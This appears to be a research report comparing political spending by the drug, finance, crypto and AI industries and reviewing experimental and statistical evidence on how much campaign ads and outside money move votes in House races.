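Drug companies spend mainly on lobbyists. Wouters (2020), in *Lobbying Expenditures and Campaign Contributions by the Pharmaceutical and Health Product Industry*, found that from 1999 to 2018, in 2018 dollars, the industry spent $4.7 billion on federal lobbying and $414 million on federal candidates, parties and outside groups. Lobbying was about 92 percent of the total. The $414 million included $165 million from PACs, $152 million from individuals, and $96 million in "soft money" (unlimited gifts to parties, which Congress banned in 2002) and gifts to outside groups.

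The drug industry spent an average of $233 million a year on lobbying, with a peak of $318 million in 2009, when Congress was debating the Affordable Care Act, which affected drug prices. The industry's campaign contributions were also unusually high in the 2000 and 2002 cycles, when Congress was considering a Medicare prescription drug benefit.

Drug company spending spiked most sharply in the states. Over 20 years, the companies gave $877 million to state candidates and committees, more than twice their federal contributions, and three-quarters of it went to ballot measure campaigns. They gave $197 million in California in 2005, $123 million there in 2016 and $61 million in Ohio in 2017, which together made up 43 percent of the $877 million. All three totals coincided with ballot measures on drug prices. Voters rejected every measure, including a milder one that the industry supported.

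An average would have predicted none of them. If AI companies behave the same way, their spending will depend less on the election calendar than on whether a particular bill or ballot measure threatens their business. The 2026 local ballot fights over data centers could be an early example.

Between peaks, the drug industry's lobbying spending grows slowly. It reached $373.7 million in 2022, a record at the time (Pink Sheet's *Pharma Spent Record Amount on Lobbying in 2022*), and $378.6 million in 2023 (Citeline's *With Reform Efforts Persisting, PBM Trade Association Sets Lobbying Record*). Washington Examiner's *Federal lobbying hit record $4.4 billion in 2024* gives $384 million for 2024. The article labels this figure "health sector", but it fits the drug industry's earlier totals and is far too low for health care as a whole, which spent $1.2 billion on lobbying in 2019 and 2020 combined.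 Spending therefore grew about 3 percent from 2022 to 2024, probably less than inflation.

The drug industry gives the most to lawmakers who work on health legislation. Wouters found that 39 of its 40 top recipients, 20 in the House and 20 in the Senate, had served on committees that handle such bills. The amounts are modest. KFF Health News found that drug company PACs had given members of Congress about $12 million by the middle of 2018, compared with $16 million in the 2016 cycle, the highest in ten years.

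AI companies have begun to build lobbying operations, but those that sell little besides AI still spend far less than the drug industry's trade association, PhRMA. OpenAI spent nearly $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025 and Anthropic spent $3.1 million (Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*). PhRMA spent nearly $29.7 million in the first nine months of that year (Sludge's *Lobbying Hits Record Highs Under Trump* (2025)).

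Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* gives a much larger estimate of almost $130 million paid to lobbyists for AI-related work in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google spending the most. The amount spent on AI alone must be lower, since lobbying reports do not split a client's spending by issue.

Lobbying's share of AI's federal political spending depends heavily on which of these figures is used. If 2026 lobbying matched 2025, that share would be about 13 percent counting only OpenAI and Anthropic, and about 76 percent using Bloomberg Government's broad count. The first mix resembles crypto's, while the second is closer to the drug industry's.

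### Finance

Finance spends more than the other two industries combined. Americans for Financial Reform, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules for banks, adds up the sector's campaign contributions and lobbying for each election cycle. Its totals were $1.6 billion for 2011–12 (Fortune, 2017), $1.4 billion for 2013–14 (ThinkAdvisor, 2015), $2.0 billion for 2015–16 (Fortune, 2017), $1.88 billion for 2017–18 (the group's *Wall Street Money in Washington*, 2019) and $2.9 billion for 2019–20 (the group's *Wall Street Money in Washington*, 2021).

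Of the $2.9 billion, $933 million went to lobbying. Individuals and PACs gave another $983 million that analysts could assign to a party, 53 percent of it to Democrats and 47 percent to Republicans. The remaining $981 million went mostly to super PACs and similar groups.

Finance's super PAC money was several times larger than crypto's has ever been, but most of it went to groups trying to help one party win, whereas crypto donors built a group devoted solely to crypto policy. The largest recipient of finance money was the Senate Leadership Fund, the Republican Senate super PAC, which received $183.6 million.

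In 2019–20, 591 financial companies and trade associations spent at least $500,000 each, up from more than 340 in 2013–14. The sector often funded both sides of the same race. In Georgia's two Senate contests, the Republicans David Perdue and Kelly Loeffler received $10.0 million and $9.3 million from the sector. Jon Ossoff and Raphael Warnock, the Democrats who beat them, received $6.5 million and $5.3 million.

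Totals like these overstate what finance spends on financial policy. The largest source was Bloomberg LP, at $157.9 million, because the count includes contributions from its founder, Michael Bloomberg, who was mainly trying to defeat Trump. Tom Steyer, a former hedge fund manager whose political work is mostly about climate change, added $70.7 million. Together the two accounted for almost 12 percent of the sector's contributions. Broad counts of AI donors' giving have the same problem.

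### Growth from cycle to cycle

The industries' growth rates differ widely, as the table shows. The last two rows use Public Citizen's count of corporate gifts to super PACs, which covers all industries.

| Series | Earlier | Later | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairshake network, ads, 2024 to 2026 | $133.0M | $154.5M | 1.16 |
| Fairshake network, fundraising, 2024 to 2026 | $260.1M | $147.1M | 0.57 |
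| Drug industry, annual lobbying, 2022 to 2024 | $373.7M | $384M | 1.03 |
| Finance, all spending, 2014 to 2016 | $1.4B | $2.0B | 1.43 |
| Finance, all spending, 2016 to 2018 | $2.0B | $1.88B | 0.94 |
| Finance, all spending, 2018 to 2020 | $1.88B | $2.9B | 1.54 |
| Corporate gifts to super PACs, 2022 to 2024 | $184.1M | $461.5M | 2.51 |
| Corporate gifts to super PACs, 2024 to mid-2026 | $461.5M | $646M | 1.40 |

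Finance spending rises by about half in presidential cycles and falls slightly or levels off in midterms. *Insurers, trade groups seek influence via donations in divisive election* (Hilton, 2024) reports that insurers, who are part of the sector, also gave more in the presidential cycle, with $127 million in 2019–20 and $83 million in 2021–22. AI's only full cycle was a midterm and the next is presidential, so AI spending might rise for that reason alone. But part of finance's increase went to the presidential race. Without the roughly $391 million that went there in 2019–20, the ratio of presidential-cycle to midterm spending falls from 1.54 to about 1.33. The lower ratio is the better guide for AI super PACs if they continue to concentrate on Congress.

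Fairshake, by contrast, spent more in a midterm than in the presidential cycle before it, probably because it already had a large reserve and its fight over crypto legislation was unfinished. Leading the Future also has a reserve, though a smaller one.

Public Citizen's data on corporate gifts to super PACs also help show whether Fairshake was a one-off. These gifts totaled $12.8 million in 2010, the year of *Citizens United*, and did not exceed $118 million in any cycle before 2022. They jumped to $461.5 million in 2024, when crypto companies gave more than a third of the money, and had reached $646 million by the middle of 2026 (Public Citizen, *New Report Exposes Unprecedented Corporate Spending in 2026 Midterm Elections*, 2026).

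By Claypool's earlier count, which runs through March 2026, crypto, technology and online betting companies had supplied $294 million of the $517.5 million given by then. Online betting companies adopted the crypto model at about the same time as AI companies. Their super PAC, Win for America, received $43 million, almost all of it from FanDuel and DraftKings.

Claypool's counts exclude nonprofits and state committees, cover only disclosed gifts of $5,000 or more, and treat Andreessen and Horowitz's gifts as corporate. Still, an error of $50 million either way would not change the trend. Single-industry super PACs have spread from one industry to at least three in two cycles, so AI companies are less likely to abandon the approach after one disappointing election.

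### Spending compared with revenue

Comparing political spending with sales shows whether an industry spends a lot for its size. Wouters calculated that the drug industry's lobbying and contributions, including state contributions, came to about 0.1 percent of what Americans spent on prescription drugs over the same 20 years, or a little over $1 for every $1,000. Election money alone came to about 23 cents per $1,000. The true ratio is somewhat lower because the political spending total also includes makers of medical devices and other health products.

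Crypto spends far more for its size. White wrote in *FollowTheCrypto.org* in 2024 that the industry was worth less than $20 billion, even by generous estimates, yet was outspending the oil and drug industries on elections. Coinbase's stock market value alone is well above $20 billion, so the estimate is probably closer to annual revenue than to market value. If it is revenue, Fairshake's 2024 ads cost at least $3.30 per $1,000 of revenue, about 14 times the drug industry's rate.

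Finance spends the most on politics in total, lobbying included, but a smaller share of its revenue than the drug industry does. The two shares would be equal if finance took in about $1.3 trillion a year, and American banks, insurers and investment firms take in considerably more than that.

AI's election spending as a share of revenue depends on which companies are counted. Its $80 million in super PAC spending comes to $40 million a year. That would match crypto's share if AI revenue were about $12 billion a year, and the drug industry's share if it were about $170 billion. Counting only companies that mainly sell AI models would put AI between the two. Counting all the revenue of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, which together take in more than $1 trillion a year, would put AI below the drug industry.

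Revenue may also be the wrong measure for a young industry, since its owners care more about what their companies will be worth later. Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, put Coinbase's value at $85 billion in 2025. The $64.3 million in political spending that Citation Needed attributes to Coinbase is less than 0.1 percent of that. Crypto's spending looks ordinary relative to what donors stand to gain or lose, and AI companies could increase theirs many times over without much strain.

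### Why so little money

Economists have long wondered why any industry spends so little. In 1972, Gordon Tullock observed that the favours interest groups seek from government are worth far more than the sums they give politicians. If political money bought policy at that price, companies would be expected to keep giving until the bargain disappeared. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder returned to the puzzle in a 2003 paper called *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?*

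Alexander noted that Americans spent about $5 billion on the 2018 election, counting candidates, parties, PACs and small donors, and $12 billion on almonds. The oil industry's revenue is $500 billion a year, and 1 percent of that would have paid for the whole election. Fairshake raised $260 million for 2024, far more than the next-largest groups of its kind. The super PAC of AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, raised $87 million, and the realtors' super PAC raised $20 million.

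One proposed answer is that election money has low returns because ads move few votes. The drug industry's spending fits this explanation. It put most of its money into lobbying and spent its largest election sums on ballot measures, where voters decide on the law itself. But low returns on ads can't explain why companies spend so little overall. Wouters notes that PhRMA backed the Affordable Care Act only after the Obama administration and a senior senator promised that Medicare would not negotiate drug prices and that cheaper drugs could not be imported from Canada. A concession like that is worth many times what the industry spends on lobbying in a year.

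Free-riding is a better explanation for older industries. A favourable law helps every company in an industry, even those that paid nothing, so each has a reason to let others pay. The problem is worse in industries with many companies of similar size. Finance has hundreds of large spenders, and its biggest companies are small compared with the sector. Trade associations partly solve this, but the drug industry's association, PhRMA, accounted for only 9 percent of the industry's lobbying.

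Ansolabehere and colleagues argued instead that most campaign giving is a way of taking part in politics, like volunteering, and not an investment. Individuals supply most of the money, and they give because they care about the result. This explains Bloomberg's and Steyer's giving, and probably much of Bankman-Fried's. It also fits many of the AI company employees who gave to candidates and PACs favouring stronger safeguards, since few of them could expect a financial return from stricter rules.

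Fear of backlash also discourages companies from political spending, especially on attack ads. Fairshake's ads typically do not mention cryptocurrency, which reduces the risk of backlash from voters, but a super PAC must still name its donors. After FTX collapsed, many lawmakers promised to give its executives' contributions to charity. OpenAI faced a similar but milder backlash when its staff revolted over Greg Brockman's giving.

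Crypto and AI companies broke the pattern mainly because they avoided the free-rider problem. Andreessen Horowitz owns stakes in many AI companies, so it captures a large share of any benefit from light regulation and can pay for a campaign without waiting for others. Coinbase and Ripple were in a similar position in crypto, where regulators threatened their core business. A few rich donors can also decide quickly because they don't need the approval of hundreds of members. Companies had been free to give to super PACs since 2010 and mostly chose not to, so legal limits do not explain the timing.

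If this explanation is right, a young industry's political spending will be large but unstable. Leading the Future depends on three large gifts, so losing one donor could cut its budget by a third. Finance does not have this weakness because its largest source supplied only about 5 percent of its spending in 2019–20.

Low returns and backlash may still affect what these donors do next. Fairshake's 2024 record encouraged imitators, but about half of its 2026 money backed losing candidates, according to White. If donors treat their contributions as investments, such losses should make them cut back or shift toward lobbying. If they care more about the threat that a large reserve poses to lawmakers, they may keep giving even when their candidates lose.

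## Randomised experiments on political ads and voter contact

The return on AI donors' spending depends first on whether ads and other campaign contacts change votes. Randomised experiments offer the most reliable evidence. In general elections, the average persuasion effect in these experiments is close to zero by election day. Effects appear larger in primaries, where the two main AI networks spent about four-fifths of their money, but researchers have run far fewer experiments there.

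### How chance removes the selection effect

Suppose a super PAC backs some candidates and ignores others. The difference between the two groups' average vote shares has two parts:

*observed difference = effect of the ads + difference that would have existed without the ads*

The second part is the selection effect. Random assignment makes it average out to zero, even for differences that nobody thought to measure.

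Randomised experiments are still subject to chance error. In an evenly split electorate, an experiment that shows an ad to 500 people and withholds it from another 500 has a standard error (the typical size of that error) of about three points. Cutting it to half a point takes about 40,000 people in total. Ads usually move votes by about a point, so one ordinary experiment can't tell a useful ad from a useless one. Researchers therefore pool many experiments in a meta-analysis, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

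Field experiments randomise real campaign activity across voters, households or places, then measure votes or opinions. They are realistic but expensive. In survey experiments, researchers pay people to watch an ad online and immediately ask them how they would vote. These experiments are cheap and precise, but they measure the reaction of attentive viewers a minute or two after the ad ends.

### Television ads in Texas

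The best-known field experiment on televised campaign ads took place in Texas in January 2006, when Governor Rick Perry was running for re-election. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues worked with Perry's campaign to run about $2 million of television and radio ads, and reported the experiment in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011). They randomly assigned when the ads started in each of 18 media markets and how much television time each market got, while interviewers phoned about 1,000 registered voters a day.

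The television ads improved Perry's standing by about 6 points at the highest volume. J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, reports in its summary *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads* that the average effect was 4.73 points in the weeks the ads ran and −0.17 points the week after. Radio had no significant effect.

J-PAL puts the cost at less than $5 per persuaded voter, which would be very cheap if the effect had lasted. Gerber and colleagues concluded that the ads worked by priming, meaning that they brought pleasant thoughts about Perry to mind for a few days but didn't change voters' underlying judgement of him.

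The Texas result is weak evidence about how well ads work late in a campaign. It comes from one positive ad for a sitting governor that ran months before the general election, when voters were hearing little from the other side. Later data from the same campaign, which one of the researchers supplied for a 2017 review, showed no detectable effect close to election day.

### Voter contact in general elections

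*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) is the broadest collection of field evidence, pooling 40 existing field experiments with nine new ones. For contact within two months of a general election, the average effect was 0.13 percentage points among the people contacted, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.55. That is about one persuaded voter for every 800 contacted, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading.

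When campaigns contacted voters more than two months before the election, the average effect was 2.1 points if researchers measured opinions right away and −0.6 points if they measured later. In one experiment, mail in state legislative races raised support by 3.0 points months before the election. The gain was gone when researchers asked the same voters again nearer the vote, and the same mailers had no detectable effect when sent late.

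Kalla and Broockman's own studies tested door-to-door canvassing by Working America, a national canvassing organisation. They enrolled voters in an online survey that seemed unrelated to the campaign. Canvassers then visited these voters, giving some a political message and others a placebo conversation. In Ohio's 2016 Senate race, the visits raised support for the Democrat by about 6 points in late August, but the gain had disappeared by election day. The same organisation raised turnout by nearly two points in North Carolina that autumn, so poor canvassing doesn't explain the lost gain in Ohio.

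The exceptions involve unusual effort or unusual opponents:

- Mail gained 3.9 points when a campaign first surveyed voters individually to find the persuadable ones, a strategy suited to opponents with very unpopular positions.
- A candidate who personally knocked on doors gained about 21 points among the people reached, though the confidence interval runs from near zero to 41.
- Working America used early experiments to find persuadable groups and then concentrated on them. In a brief for campaigns, Kalla and Broockman credit this targeting with 5.6 extra votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race. That estimate comes from comparisons that were not fully randomised.

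An AI super PAC could copy the targeting, but it would have to run large experiments early in each state, and in some states the method finds no persuadable group.

The review has much stronger evidence on mail, phone calls and visits than on the television and online ads that super PACs mostly buy. Only two of its 29 late general-election estimates concern television, and only two concern online ads. The television estimates are −0.4 and 1.2 points, and neither differs reliably from zero. The shortage of online evidence matters more now because digital ads grew from 2 or 3 percent of political ad spending in 2016 to 18 percent in 2020, according to the Cato Institute.

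### Testing ads in surveys

Survey experiments fill some of this gap. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, reports 59 of them, run during the 2016 presidential campaign with 49 real ads and 34,000 people. In each of 29 weeks, a new national sample watched one or two campaign ads or, for comparison, a car insurance ad. The average ad moved vote intention by 0.7 points in the intended direction, which was not statistically significant. It changed the candidate's favorability by a small but detectable amount.

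Coppock and colleagues looked for conditions under which ads work much better and found few. Attack ads did about as well as positive ones, and ads from outside groups did no better than ads from candidates. People in battleground states, who were already seeing far more ads, responded about as much as people elsewhere, which suggests that additional ads don't quickly become less effective in a crowded race.

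The largest body of ad tests comes from campaigns themselves. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyses every candidate-persuasion video that 51 Democratic and left-leaning campaigns tested on the Swayable platform in 2018 and 2020. The archive covers 146 experiments, 617 ads and more than 500,000 respondents, and it includes the ads that failed.

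| Races | Average effect of one ad on vote choice | Spread of true effects between ads |
|---|---|---|
| Below president, 2018 | 2.3 points | 1.4 points |
| Below president, 2020 | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |
| President, 2020 | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |

The spread is the standard deviation of the ads' true effects after removing sampling noise. It averages about half the mean, so an ad that is 50 percent better or worse than average is common. Guessing which ads are better is hard. Hewitt and colleagues rated the ads on features such as tone, messenger, emotion and use of facts, and in only one of 39 comparisons did a feature have the same significant effect in every kind of race. (Pushier ads improved favorability in both sets of 2020 races, but they did not reliably change votes.)

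Testing ads is therefore worth paying for. If ad effects follow a bell curve, the best of six randomly drawn ads is, on average, 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. If the standard deviation is half the mean effect, a campaign that could identify its best ad perfectly would get about 65 percent more persuasion from it than from an average ad.

Real ad tests are noisy and cost money, so Hewitt and colleagues simulated how much a campaign should spend on them. They assumed that each ad cost $15,000 to make, each test respondent cost $2.50, and each net vote took $200 of airtime without testing. With a $1 million budget, testing added 1,581 votes to the 5,000 the campaign would otherwise have won. With $5 million, it added 15,197 votes to 25,000. Spending about a tenth of the media budget on tests worked best.

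These gains may be overestimated. The simulation assumes that an ad that is twice as effective in a survey is also twice as effective on television, and Hewitt and colleagues know of no test of that assumption. Four of the eight co-authors have a financial interest in Swayable. For AI groups, the gains probably fall toward the lower end, since a group that spreads its budget over many races must make and test new ads for each candidate.

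Opponents test their ads as well. Swayable, a company that sells ad tests, had clients in 20 of the 36 House races that the Cook Political Report rated toss-ups in 2022. In *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026*, Swayable reports testing ads for most battleground House campaigns in 2025 and argues that the best 10% of ads can persuade people on any issue. Swayable has a commercial interest in this claim, but the claim fits the academic finding that an ad's subject is a poor guide to its effect. An AI group therefore can't assume that ads about AI will work better or worse than ads about other subjects.

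### Primaries and little-known candidates

The main reason to expect ads to have larger effects in primaries is that every candidate has the same party label, so an ad may be one of the few things a voter has to go on. In a general election, most voters can tell from the label alone which candidate best fits their views, and those who follow the news have already heard the main arguments.

Field experiments suggest that voter contact has larger effects in primaries than late in general elections, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. Kalla and Broockman's average for primaries is 4.5 points, more than 30 times their figure for late general-election contact. They describe the effect as significant, but its confidence interval, −1.4 to 10.4, includes zero. The average comes from only seven estimates, including one of 42 points from a candidate's own canvassing that could plausibly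 be anywhere from 5 to 80. The two precise estimates are much smaller, at 1.4 points for mail and 0.4 for automated calls. Weighting all seven strictly by precision gives an average of about 1.2 points. None of the seven tested television or online ads.

Kalla and Broockman's study of Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor is more encouraging for spenders. Working America canvassed voters six weeks before the vote, and a week later the estimated gain for its candidate was about 11 points. In the campaign's last week the estimate was still 9 points, but its confidence interval included zero. If primary effects do last that long, their durability may matter more than their initial size.

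Ballot measures also lack party labels, and the evidence on them is better. Across 23 estimates, the average effect was 3.2 points, with an interval from 1.4 to 5.0. Most of those campaigns used mail. So in local votes on data centers, developers and their opponents can both expect more persuasion per contact than in a House race in November.

One comparison in North Carolina comes close to isolating the effect of party labels on the ballot. In 2016, canvassers left leaflets about the governor's race, in which the ballot showed candidates' parties, and a state Supreme Court race, in which it didn't. The leaflets raised support by about 3.5 points in the governor's race and 9 points in the court race. The difference is in the expected direction, but the estimates are too noisy to rule out equal effects.

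It is less clear whether ads work better for little-known candidates when the party label is present. In Hewitt and colleagues' archive, 2020 ads moved votes by 1.2 points for lower offices and 0.8 for president. Their 2018 figure is higher but less reliable, because people who saw no campaign ad were more likely to answer "no opinion" and the analysis dropped those answers. Late mail in state legislative general elections had no detectable effect, even though those candidates are among the least known. The absence of a party label probably matters more than a candidate's obscurity.

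Coppock and colleagues' results count somewhat against the idea that ads work better in primaries. Ads during the 2016 presidential primaries raised favorability slightly less than general-election ads did. But the experiments asked how people would vote in November, not in the primary, and viewers already knew several of the candidates well. In an open House primary, where an AI super PAC's money might have the most effect, the primary vote is the one that matters and the candidates are less well known.

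### From one viewer to a House district

An effect on one viewer has to pass through several steps before it becomes votes. Suppose a group spends $1 million on ads in the general election for a House seat where 300,000 people vote. The calculation is:

*gain in vote share = effect on a viewer × attention × reach × share of the effect that survives*

The starting point is 1.5 points, Hewitt and colleagues' 2020 average for lower offices when they count each respondent as simply for or against the candidate. The other inputs are assumptions:

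- **Attention:** People at home look away or leave the room, so an ad has half the effect it has on a paid survey respondent.
- **Reach:** In the final week, 60 percent of the district's voters see the ad.
- **Decay:** The effect halves every day, and viewers' last sight of the ad is spread evenly over the week before they vote. On average, about a fifth of the effect is left.

| Step | Central case | Generous case |
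|---|---|---|
| Effect right after viewing | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Attention | 50% | 100% |
| Reach | 60% | 80% |
| Effect left when people vote | 20% | 50% |
| **Gain in vote share** | **0.09 points** | **0.6 points** |
| **Gain in margin** | **0.18 points** | **1.2 points** |

In the central case, about 270 votes change, which moves the margin by 540 votes. That would change the result only for a candidate who was going to lose by less than 0.18 points. The generous case assumes the effect halves every three days, a slower decay than the Texas results suggest.

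This method assumes that repeated ads renew a single effect. Assuming instead that their effects add up gives a larger answer. Comparing surveys with studies of actual spending and votes, Hewitt and colleagues estimated that watching an ad in a survey has about 100 times the effect of one airing at home, a ratio that *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* leaves unchanged. By that ratio, one airing has an effect of 0.015 points per viewer. If it costs 6 cents to reach a voter once and a third of those voters live in the district, $1 million buys about 18 airings per voter. Their combined effect is 0.28 points of vote share, or 0.56 points of margin. This figure already allows for inattention and decay, since it comes from real elections.

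In a primary, the same ads could have a considerably larger effect. If the initial effect doubles to 3 points and 80 percent of it lasts, as in Philadelphia, the central case rises from 0.09 to 0.72 points. Slower decay accounts for a factor of four and the larger initial effect for a factor of two. But the 80 percent figure comes from one canvassing experiment with a noisy follow-up, and the effect of a television ad may fade faster than that of a doorstep conversation.

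### Repetition, replies and news coverage

Survey experiments measure the effect of one or two more ads in a campaign where voters may see dozens. Coppock and colleagues say their results don't show the effect of a whole advertising campaign. The Texas experiment varied the amount of airtime, and more airtime produced larger gains, but the experiment lasted only three weeks. These studies don't show whether the twentieth ad adds as much as the second, which is why the two calculations above differ by a factor of three.

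These experiments also mostly leave out opponents' replies. When researchers randomise individual voters, the other side can't tell who saw the ad and so can't reply to only those people. Kalla and Broockman count this as an advantage, because it means the near-zero effects in general elections can't be the result of two campaigns cancelling each other out. But it limits the experiments' use in forecasting, because a super PAC that enters a race may draw in money for the other side. In New York's 12th District, the groups that supported Alex Bores far outspent Leading the Future's network. An ad's measured effect is therefore closer to an upper limit on what a spender gains when opponents match the money.

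Experiments that randomise which voters see an ad also miss the effect of news coverage of the spending, for a similar reason. If a local paper reports that AI investors are trying to buy a seat, voters who saw the ads and voters who didn't can both read the story, so comparing the two groups cancels its effect. The coverage might hurt the candidate the investors support or make a little-known candidate famous. Randomising whole media markets, as Gerber and colleagues did, can capture some local coverage and conversation, but national stories reach every market at once. Survey experiments that vary an ad's named sponsor can measure how people react to the source of the money, but not how many voters would learn of it during a real campaign.

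## Statistical studies of money in House races

Experiments leave out most of the ways opponents, allies and potential candidates respond to a big spender. Studies of past races include these responses because they use actual spending and votes. But donors chose where that money went, so researchers have to separate its effect from donors' reasons for choosing those races. The better studies imply that an extra $1 million of advertising, at the prices candidates pay, moves the margin in a House general election by about one percentage point if the other side doesn't reply. Outside groups probably get a smaller effect for the same money in general elections, and they may do better in primaries.

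### Money follows likely winners and close races

Commentators often note that the higher spender wins about 90 percent of House races, but most of those races are for safe seats, where the money makes no difference. Donors in a safe seat give to the incumbent because the incumbent is going to win. According to LegBranch's *The who, what, when, where, and why of congressional campaign spending*, candidates in an average safe seat spend about $500,000 between them, compared with more than $2.5 million in a race that the Cook Political Report rates a toss-up.

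In close races, the correlation between spending and votes understates the effect of spending. Jacobson (1990) reported in *The Effects of Campaign Spending in House Elections* that in eight elections from 1972 on, incumbents who spent more received fewer votes and lost more often. This happens because incumbents raise and spend more when a strong challenger threatens them, and strong challengers take votes. The selection effect therefore makes a super PAC that supports safe incumbents look effective and one that supports struggling campaigns look ineffective, even if their ads are equally good.

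### Jacobson and the dispute over incumbents

Jacobson's 1990 article was a reply to Donald Green and Jonathan Krasno, who had studied 236 House races from 1978 in which an incumbent faced a challenger. Their basic regression predicted the challenger's vote share from both candidates' spending, the previous result in the district, and the challenger's party and political experience. Each extra $100,000 that a challenger spent went with 3.3 more points of the vote. Each extra $100,000 from the incumbent took only 0.2 points from the challenger, which is indistinguishable from zero. (A sum of $100,000 in 1978 is worth about $500,000 today.)

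Green and Krasno thought this understated what incumbents get for their money, because incumbents spend most when they are in danger. They looked for an instrument, meaning something that affects an incumbent's spending but has no other connection to the vote, and chose the incumbent's spending in the previous election as a measure of how readily that person raises money. With this correction, they estimated that $100,000 was worth 4.9 points to a challenger and 4.5 to an incumbent.

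Jacobson objected that the instrument was connected to the vote after all. An incumbent who spent heavily in 1976 had often faced a strong opponent that year, and a district that produces one strong challenger tends to produce another. Incumbents' and challengers' spending also had nearly equal effects only in 1978. When Jacobson repeated the analysis for four other elections, challengers' money clearly had more effect than incumbents' money, and in 1984 and 1986 the incumbents' effect was too small to detect.

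The record of losing incumbents also cast doubt on Green and Krasno's calculation that an incumbent within three points of defeat could reach a comfortable 60 percent by spending about $180,000. Incumbents who lost between 1978 and 1986 fell short by less than three points on average, and two-thirds of them had spent more than $180,000.

Jacobson also had a newer kind of evidence, a 1986 poll that tracked the same voters over the last six weeks of the campaign. Challengers' spending explained changes in their responses far better than incumbents' spending did. Jacobson's explanation is that incumbents spend two years making themselves known, while most challengers start out unknown, and voters are reluctant to choose someone they know nothing about.

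Jacobson conceded that the method might not be able to settle the dispute, since almost anything that attracts contributions also attracts votes. Nearly three decades later, researchers still disagreed about the effect of incumbents' spending, but most accepted that challengers' spending matters. The finding about challengers is the useful one for AI groups, because money does more for an unknown candidate than for a famous one.

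### Levitt's rematches

In *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending*, Levitt (1994) studied House races in which the same two candidates met more than once, so he did not need to find an instrumental variable. Taking the difference between the two contests removes the effects of whatever stayed the same, including the candidates' talent and the district's character. If the challenger spent more the second time and did no better, the extra money probably had little effect.

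Levitt estimated the effect of challenger spending at about a tenth of what earlier studies had found, and concluded that spending has an extremely small effect on House results no matter who does it. If the 3.3 points from 1978 is typical of those earlier studies, a tenth of it is somewhat over half a point of vote share per $1 million in today's money, or a little over one point of margin.

However, the estimate from rematches may be too low for newcomers, because voters in a rematch already know the challenger and learn less from advertising. Subtracting one contest from the other also doesn't remove the effects of anything that changed between them. For example, a challenger who came close the first time may attract more money because the incumbent has since become weaker, which would push the estimate up.

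### Neighbouring counties with different television

Television markets allow a cleaner comparison. Nielsen, the audience-measurement company, assigns almost every American county to a single market, and federal rules make cable companies carry that market's local stations. Two neighbouring counties in the same state can therefore see very different numbers of political ads if they are in different markets. Campaigns buy airtime for a whole market, and border counties hold on average only about 5 percent of a market's people, so their voters have little influence on how many ads a campaign buys. This makes the difference in ads between the two counties close to random.

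*Political Advertising and Election Results* (Spenkuch and Toniatti, 2018) compares neighboring counties in different television markets during the presidential elections of 2004, 2008 and 2012. One pair is Fayette and Shelby counties in Illinois, which are both rural and have about 22,000 people each. Where the average resident saw about 22 more ads for one candidate than for the other, the margin moved by about half a percentage point in that candidate's favor. Total turnout didn't change, but the mix of Democrats and Republicans who voted did, and Spenkuch and Toniatti attribute much of the effect to this change in who voted.

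*The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) extended the method to races below the presidency. It covered more than 4,500 races from 2000 to 2018, including 3,859 for the House. For each race, it measured how many more broadcast ads supported the Democrat than the Republican in the last 64 days, counting ads from candidates, parties and outside groups. One analysis followed all counties over time, and the other compared only neighbouring counties across media market borders. The table gives the change in two-party vote share from an advantage of 100 ads.

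| Office | All counties | Border counties |
|---|---|---|
| President | 0.027 points | 0.018 points |
| Senate | 0.055 | 0.038 |
| Governor | 0.087 | 0.055 |
| House | 0.091 | 0.084 |
| State attorney general | 0.260 | 0.192 |
| State treasurer | 0.337 | 0.352 |

In presidential races, a comparison that adjusted only for the year gave an effect of 0.158 points, almost nine times the border estimate. Selection therefore accounted for nearly all of the apparent effect of advertising.

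An ad has three to five times as much effect in a House race as in a presidential one, and an even larger effect in races for offices that voters barely follow. Sides and colleagues attribute this to persuasion, since voters know less about candidates for lower offices and can learn more from an ad. The researchers found no consistent effect on which party's supporters turned out, which conflicts with Spenkuch and Toniatti's account. Ads in one race also had little effect on other races on the same ballot, as one would expect if the ads were changing minds about particular candidates.

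House ads still have a small effect relative to the number that groups run. Within a pair of border counties, one party's advantage in House ads typically varied by about 175 ads, which corresponds to 0.15 points of vote share. A swing from an extreme deficit to an extreme advantage changed vote share by only 0.9 points.

Sides and colleagues also estimated that a vote costs about $365 in presidential races, $200 in Senate races and $125 in governor's races. They give no comparable House figure, but the Senate and governor figures allow a rough estimate. At those prices, $1 million of ads would win 5,000 to 8,000 votes. If only a third of the people who see the ads live in the House district, that falls to 1,700 to 2,700 votes. In a race with 300,000 voters, that is 0.6 to 0.9 points of vote share, or 1.1 to 1.8 points of margin.

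The larger of the two main estimates from the experimental evidence was 0.56 points of margin for the same money. One point per $1 million is a fair compromise, though it could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Airtime has become more expensive since 2018, which favors the lower part of the range. Both border studies cover only broadcast television, so they don't show whether an AI group would do better to buy cable or online ads.

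Sides and colleagues found that ads aired in the summer had no effect on the result, while ads aired in September worked about as well as those aired in October. This fits the rapid decay of ad effects in the Texas experiment, and it suggests that groups may gain little by spending early to define a candidate before the general election.

### Looking for the effect of outside groups

Most of this research combines ads from every source or looks only at candidates' money. The few studies that isolate outside spending have mostly found no effect.

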